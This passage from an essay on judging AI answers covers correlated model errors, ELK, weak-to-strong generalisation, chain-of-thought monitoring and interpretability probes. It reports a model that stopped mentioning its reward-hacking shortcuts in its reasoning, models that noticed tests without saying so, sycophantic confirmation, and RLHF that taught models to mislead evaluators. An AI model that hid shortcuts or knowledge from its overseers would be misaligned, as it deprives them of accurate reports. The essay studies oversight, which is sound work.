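Now suppose that four of the sources copy the fifth. The majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one source, yet every vote is 5–0. Partial copying usually gives a result between this and full independence. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes three trading signals from language models whose errors had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal. Independent signals would have reached 64.9%.

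### Gurus and rumours

Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if they all accepted it uncritically.

Suppose a novice has heard X assert a claim and then learns that Y agrees. The Bayes factor for Y's agreement is:

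chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false

Y's agreement multiplies the odds that X is right by a factor, which is the share of X's true claims that Y accepts divided by the share of X's false claims that Y accepts. If Y accepts 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, the factor is 2. If Y follows X blindly, or agrees 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the factor is 1. Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right. For example, Y might have run a separate experiment, or looked hard for flaws in X's reasons and found none.

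The philosopher David Coady objected in 2006 that non-independent opinions sometimes do add something, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is correct, but uncritical followers may not always fit it, because people choose whom to follow. Suppose a guru is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, who is right 50% of the time. This guru's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If people are four times as likely to follow a good guru as a bad one, learning that somebody follows this one raises that chance to 82%, even if the follower never thinks about the answer. A widespread rumour may also deserve slightly more belief than a new one, if people tend not to repeat rumours they find absurd.

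Coady gave a qualified defence of counting experts, but also saw some truth in Goldman's principle, which he illustrated with what economists call information cascades. Suppose two diners choose a restaurant because each has heard a good tip about it. A third has a tip for the place next door but decides that two tips outweigh one. Everyone after that reasons the same way, so a hundred people may end up in the restaurant because of two tips.

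### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

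Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, while nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed widely, so some of the errors are debatable.

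Forecasting errors can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent votes, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1.

Asking several models works better when a question has many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested ways of choosing among one model's solutions to 30 competition maths problems. That model's own most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the answer favoured by a panel of four different models was right 56.7% of the time. Wrong answers to these problems tend to differ from one another, and the panel never agreed unanimously on one. On a test with ten options per question, the panel agreed unanimously on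 a wrong answer 14.3% of the time.

A vote also can't find an answer that nobody gives. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and every model failed on 17 of them, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted fewer than half as many shared failures. More often, someone gives the right answer but the vote doesn't select it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

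Choosing a second model from a different family may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they separately accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

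Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their correlation, ρ, is 0.36. Both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but keeping ρ at 0.36 and replacing one model with another that accepts 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% instead of 9.8%. With another way of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

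Agreement is least reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers all agreed. On three standard tests, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on the hardest set 79% were. Telling the AI to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers. Giving the AI retrieved evidence against an answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and 3% to 6% of the right ones. Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and such evidence overturns 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. It would then overturn 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones, so an overturned answer needs another look, but 120 wrong answers would remain.

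### When equally good sources disagree

Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who have been equally reliable in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident, because either could have made the mistake. On this conciliatory view, a person can't dismiss a peer's answer just by pointing to the calculation in dispute. They need a separate reason, such as knowing that the friend is drunk or that the friend's answer is larger than the whole bill.

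Adam Elga supports the conciliatory view by considering repeated disagreements. If you were entitled to favour your own answer each time, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you were better at arithmetic than your friend without ever having checked who was right, which is plainly a bad way to reach that conclusion.

Thomas Kelly argues that what each person should believe also depends on what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of rain, but two forecasters misread it and say 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference at 80% doesn't make their forecast reasonable. If one of them had read the evidence correctly and said 30%, that forecaster would have had better reason to keep their forecast. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is evidence too, but denies that it replaces all the other evidence.

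Kelly has a good point about what makes a belief reasonable, but it gives little guidance to a judge who can't assess the evidence. If two AI models with equally good track records give opposite answers, the judge has no reason yet to favour either one. The judge can look for a reason by asking both models to show their working or by having them debate, just as the friends in the restaurant can check their answers with a calculator.

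### When one side knows more

Neither view tells people to split the difference with someone much less reliable. The patient who is right 60% of the time should normally defer to the doctor who is right 90% of the time. With several sources, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best rule is a weighted vote if the errors are independent and every answer is equally likely beforehand. On a yes-or-no question, the weight is:

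weight = log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

Conflicting answers can be weighed by multiplying odds. Suppose an AI system that is right 95% of the time contradicts three specialists who are each right 80% of the time. The odds are 19 to 1 for the system's answer and 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, for the specialists' answer. Combined, the odds are 64 to 19 in the specialists' favour, so they have a 77% chance of being right. But if the specialists all rely on the same textbook and are worth only one vote, the odds are 19 to 4 in the system's favour, and it has an 83% chance of being right.

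A well-informed system can be right when a consensus of experts is wrong, and the size of the consensus may not matter much. Forensic dentists agreed about bite marks for decades, but they had accepted the same method, so their judgments were not independent. But a system's average accuracy can mislead people about whether to trust it over specialists. If the system is right 95% of the time and a specialist consensus is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, the consensus will be right in about 72% of their disagreements. The most useful evidence is therefore a record of past cases in which the system contradicted specialists and somebody later found out who was right.

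If the decision can wait, the judge should ask the system what the specialists have missed and show the specialists its answer. A specialist who looks for flaws in the system's reasons and then comes to agree with it provides the partly independent agreement that Goldman asks for. If anyone can check the answer directly, as with the factor of RSA-260, it doesn't matter how many experts doubted it.

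### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the right answer when only a minority holds it. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital. Sixty say yes and on average expect 85% of the group to say yes. The other 40 say no but expect 70% to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is 79% for "yes" (0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70%) and 21% for "no". The method picks "no" because 40% of people gave that answer, more than the 21% predicted.

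*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) explains formally why this works. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. People who are unsure which is true will predict something in between, so the average prediction will also be between 60% and 90%. The actual share of people who say yes will then be higher than the average prediction if Philadelphia is the capital, and lower if it isn't.

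The method therefore needs a large group whose members answer honestly and have a reasonable idea of what others would say in either case. Their answers must also carry some information about the truth, so the method can't produce the right answer if nobody knows about Harrisburg. In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, according to MIT News.

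The method is less promising for a panel of AI models. Ai and colleagues adapted it by predicting each model's answer from the others' answers, using how often they had agreed on other questions. They proved that, in their setting, this gives the right answer an average lead no larger than majority voting does. They suggest that AI models have less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in human crowds. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the Colombian law results, where models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A small panel that shares a misconception may instead lack an informed minority.

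### Contradictions within one system's answers

A judge can also compare one system's answers with each other. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one figure is wrong, because a team can't win without getting through. The judge can see this without knowing anything about football. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize this test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose correct answers must have a known relationship, then check whether the system's answers have it.

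They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Some changes to a position shouldn't affect its rating, or should barely affect it, but occasionally they did:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board with no pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
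| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. A beginner could have noticed the contradiction without being able to find the right move. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

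Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse in a later year, which is impossible. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) developed ten such checks and measured contradictions by the profit somebody could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning and will bet at those odds. You can pay 40p for a bet that pays £1 if the first candidate loses, and another 40p for the same bet on the second. At least one must lose, so you will make at least 20p.

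More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, especially on checks involving conditional probabilities. This may partly be because better models do better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question, which gives no useful information.

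Consistency checks can also expose some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and a person can tell this without knowing which claim is true. But the check misses the error if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", because their answers are consistent. For example, if two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check proves 6 shared errors and misses the other 4.

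Training a system to give consistent answers can make consistency checks less useful. The system will rarely contradict itself, so most of its remaining errors will pass the check. If right answers always pass and 80% of wrong ones do too, passing multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.25. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the judge needs another check to find out which to reject.

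## Finding out whether the system reports what it has worked out

An AI system can work out the right answer and still give a wrong one, even without any intent to deceive. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings, and if people rate a convincing mistake above an unfamiliar truth, training rewards the mistake. Consistency checks won't catch this if the system's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

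Researchers usually call a system honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if what it reports is true. A judge who knew that a system was honest would only have to ask whether it was competent. But it is difficult to train a system to be honest about things that nobody can check.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with a camera and many other devices. These are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. The system searches through many plans for one whose predicted video people would like.

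Some of those plans swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture. The predicted video looks perfect, so the owner approves. Extra cameras would help, but a system that searches for plans with good-looking videos might eventually find one that defeats all of them.

The predictor must have taken the tampering into account, because otherwise it would have predicted a video of an empty pedestal. In this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, and the owner wants to access that knowledge by asking whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. To avoid a debate about what knowledge is, they limit the problem to plain questions with clear answers.

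### Why training can't tell two reporters apart

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. Developers train it on cases where people are sure what happened, then hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't follow.

This training could produce a direct translator, which finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. Here is how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is still there:

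| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. In the first two cases both reporters match the labels, so they have the same loss and training doesn't favor either. The third case would separate them, but developers have to leave it out because they don't know the right answer. If they included it and labeled it according to the video, they would reward the human simulator.

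Ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect. If people label 10,000 videos and mislabel 50 because of a trick of the light, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,950.

Even with perfect labels, which reporter training produces depends on something other than the labels, such as which reporter is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation that the translator needs. But they wanted a method that would succeed regardless of how the predictor worked internally, because the owner might never notice a failure.

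### Three remedies and what defeats them

Christiano and colleagues look for such a method by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would still produce a bad reporter.

The builder might start by getting better labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching the video, and then labels it truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while the watchers check for three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that predicts what the watchers believe gets this case wrong.

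The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more careful person who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could teach people more physics, perhaps through debate or by breaking questions into parts. Christiano and colleagues think the problem would remain even if these methods worked perfectly. Training a large network may take less computing than any process that both discovers the same things and explains them to people. For instance, a system that predicts how proteins fold may need much less computing than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that the available computing can produce, and this person would still know less than the predictor. A universal judge, in Christiano's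 sense, would know at least as much as the predictor.

Developers could also penalise complex reporters, since a human simulator needs a model of everything a person believes and how they reason, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the dictionary may need a very long entry to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a vault. The model of the person doesn't have to grow with the predictor, so the human simulator could eventually become the simpler of the two.

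The builder can also compare answers across cases. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera in two nearly identical thefts, and the picture later rips in only one of them. A human simulator will report a theft only in the case where the picture rips, which looks suspicious when the answers are compared. The breaker responds with a reporter that learns to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. The difficulty of passing these checks depends mostly on the people, so for a large enough predictor it could be easier than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample far from conclusive, and think there may be a check that favours honesty.

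The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledged that the center's researchers could describe a failure for every training strategy they had thought of, and invited outsiders to propose better ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tried to separate predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras.

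These counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it usually does. They are still a good reason not to assume that a reporter is honest just because it did well on easy questions. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems turn into human simulators.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran some of the first such experiments at OpenAI, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels learns the task or the supervisor's mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that the strong model ends up better than its supervisor.

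The supervisor in these experiments was a small AI model standing in for a person. The researchers trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This copy's accuracy is the ceiling in their measure of success:

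performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover 0%.

The students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of a chatbot's replies people would prefer. This last result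 is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train AI systems to behave well.

Burns and colleagues could also tell that the students were copying mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor on 60% of yes-or-no questions. In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students repeated some of the supervisors' errors.

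To reduce the copying, the researchers changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change made some results worse, particularly when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor. The method also relies on the student's initial answers being mostly right.

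Results may be worse when the supervisors are people, for two reasons. AI models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they may imitate a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's. The student models had also learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for some of this. It derives limits on the student's errors and finds that these limits come mainly from the supervisor and from what the training rewards. A good student needs an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor, and too much training on the supervisor's labels makes the student copy more of the mistakes in them. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the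 amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement, measured in the same way, is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

This would be very useful to a judge, who can measure disagreement without knowing any right answers. Disagreement doesn't prove that the student is better, though, since the student could be making new mistakes. The assumptions rule this out, but they are hard to confirm for questions that nobody can settle. Calculating the performance gap requires the right answers, so someone who relies on the method has to infer from settled questions to unsettled ones, as with any track record.

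Jan Leike, who worked on the 2023 experiments, was still calling the underlying problem unsolved in 2026.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is the easiest way to learn what a system has worked out but not reported. If a model writes in its reasoning that the camera will show a fake picture, then answers that the diamond is safe, the judge can see the problem without special tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that doing so misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily spoil the method.

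Google has since described how that can happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, yet signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small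 run and not part of any product, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that the penalty made the model mention fewer of its shortcuts.

This affects a judge who accepts every solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut. If 200 of 1,000 solutions use a shortcut, 22 of those shortcuts will go unmentioned at the starting rate, and the judge will accept 822 solutions, about 3% of which use a shortcut. If the number of shortcuts rises by 26%, to 252, and 36.4% of them go unmentioned, the judge will accept 840 solutions, about 11% of which use a shortcut. The number of mentioned shortcuts will have fallen from 178 to 160, so anyone who counted only those would think the model had improved.

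Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes one reason for a model to leave things out, but a model may also leave out steps it doesn't need to write down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

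Some models can also control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on a test of this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. The ability makes reasoning that looks clean less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that a model is hiding anything.

A judge should treat a system's written reasoning much like a witness's remarks. An admission that the system guessed or ignored a test result is strong evidence against its answer. If the reasoning contains no such admission, that is weak evidence for the answer, and how weak depends on the model and its training. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful methods could get worse as AI develops.

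### Reading a system's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the system. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry whatever it has worked out so far. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a label, such as "true" or "false". To build one, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and find the weights for the formula that best separate the two groups. They can build a probe for lying the same way, using examples in which the model lied on instruction and others in which it answered honestly.

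Probes take little compute, so they are useful for screening. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before AI reviewers, automated investigations and a human response. This monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour, which is a different task from checking whether an answer to a hard question is true.

A probe used for this task is a very small reporter, and it has the same problem as the reporter in the vault example. If people believe every true statement in the training set and disbelieve every false one, a probe that detects what people believe will do as well as one that detects truth. Including common misconceptions, such as that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, rules out a probe for what most people believe, but not one for what experts believe. Requiring the probabilities of a statement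 and its negation to add up to 100% doesn't rule out the second kind of probe either, because a sensible expert's beliefs would meet that requirement.

A probe can also detect only what its builders chose to look for. Newer tools are designed to show what a model is representing without anyone specifying it in advance. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out concepts partway through a model's calculations. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might represent "Texas" before answering "Austin". In their tests, the new version detected such intermediate steps more reliably than the old one, though they describe the result as preliminary.

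Other tools turn activations into whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of activations and describes it in words. The second is given only that description and is trained to recreate the original numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recreated numbers are close to the originals, so leaving something important out of the description tends to lower the reward. Nobody has to label anything or know in advance what the activations contain.

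Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Similarly, the AI Security Institute found that the same model recognised many tests when asked but rarely raised the possibility itself. A judge would want to find this kind of unreported knowledge, and reading the model's answers would not have revealed it.

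But the training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being accurate. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "the user is a nurse" meant something else, and the second copy would still produce the right numbers. This is less likely because both copies start from a model that already uses words in their normal senses. A description could also contain a false detail that doesn't affect the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings about Claude with independent methods.

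Researchers also tested the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with the model than agents using other methods. Tests like this are valuable because the researchers know the right answer. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed by accident, and a tool that finds hidden habits may be less good at finding hidden knowledge that nobody has words for.

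Until recently, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work inside, mainly hoped to explain the networks completely. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's December 2026 update. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

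For now, a judge with access to such a tool can use it to decide what to check more carefully. If a system reports that a bridge is safe but its activations suggest that it has detected a crack, an engineer should inspect the bridge. If the tool finds nothing, the engineer still needs to know how often the tool misses cracks that the system has detected.

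## Guarding against the judge's own errors

Every method of checking an answer leaves the last step to the judge. An engineer may inspect a bridge carelessly because a system has already rated it safe, and a reader may dismiss a good objection because they have already made up their mind. To measure how often judges make these errors, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer but someone else can.

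### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which an AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and a lot of nonsense. The non-experts face the same problem as any judge of a system that knows more than they do, except that experts can tell them afterwards how well they did.

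*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early version of this experiment. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. The researchers used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to check participants' answers. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Participants could chat with the model however they liked.

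| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the model alone and better than they did on their own. That looked encouraging, but only four people worked on each set of questions, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who did much better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real judge wouldn't. They were overconfident, too. When their combined vote on an exam question showed the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

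### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts to find out why the participants had done so well. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they didn't consult it. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that talking to the model hurt their performance. But the pattern is consistent with participants answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

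A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could explain the participants' score with the model's help. Each exam question had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as the participants did alone. The model scored 57.2% without special prompting. If people answered the 43% they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what the participants scored with its help. The close match is partly luck, because people half-know many answers and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. Still, the participants could have got this result without catching any of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer.

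This strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because it corrects mistakes only on questions that people could have answered anyway. Recchia and colleagues didn't find the same pattern on the story questions, where participants had no time to learn the answers. Some of those participants checked the model's answers by asking it for quotations and looking them up in the story.

In their own main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely each option was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct. They revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list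 of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

Participants with the lists were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers and skipping about 16 hours of research each. The lists may not have helped because they weren't very good. When specialists reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, they thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

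### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Recchia and colleagues describe two biases that could contribute to this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what you already believe, wherever the belief came from. A judge might accept an answer because a machine gave it, then read the search results as support for it.

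Many participants treated a failure to find contradictions as confirmation. One concluded that the AI's wrong answer must be right after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But if 20 minutes of research turns up no contradiction for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, finding none would raise the probability that an answer is right from 75% to only 78%, a Bayes factor of about 1.19.

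Even a careful judge will become more confident in some wrong answers, because a weak check lets most of them pass. But the contradictions the judge finds should outweigh these increases. In the example, four out of five wrong answers pass, and each pass multiplies the odds by 1.19. The fifth produces a contradiction, which cuts the odds to a quarter. Multiplied together, the five changes roughly halve the odds. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers, measured on a scale based on odds, rose instead. With only 12 wrong answers, a few misleading questions may partly explain the rise. The research was still of some use, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

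A judge can also be misled without being biased. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and have to work out what it is. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers" when the rule is really "any increasing numbers". An agreeable chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and says that both fit. If the person assumes these are random examples of the rule, it is rational to become more confident. But the chatbot chose them to match the person's guess, so they provide no evidence for it. Asking about 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

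### Training on approval

Training can make wrong answers harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers typically train one model to predict how people will rate answers, then train the AI system to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the people checking the answers. They trained small models on questions about long stories and on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes for each program.

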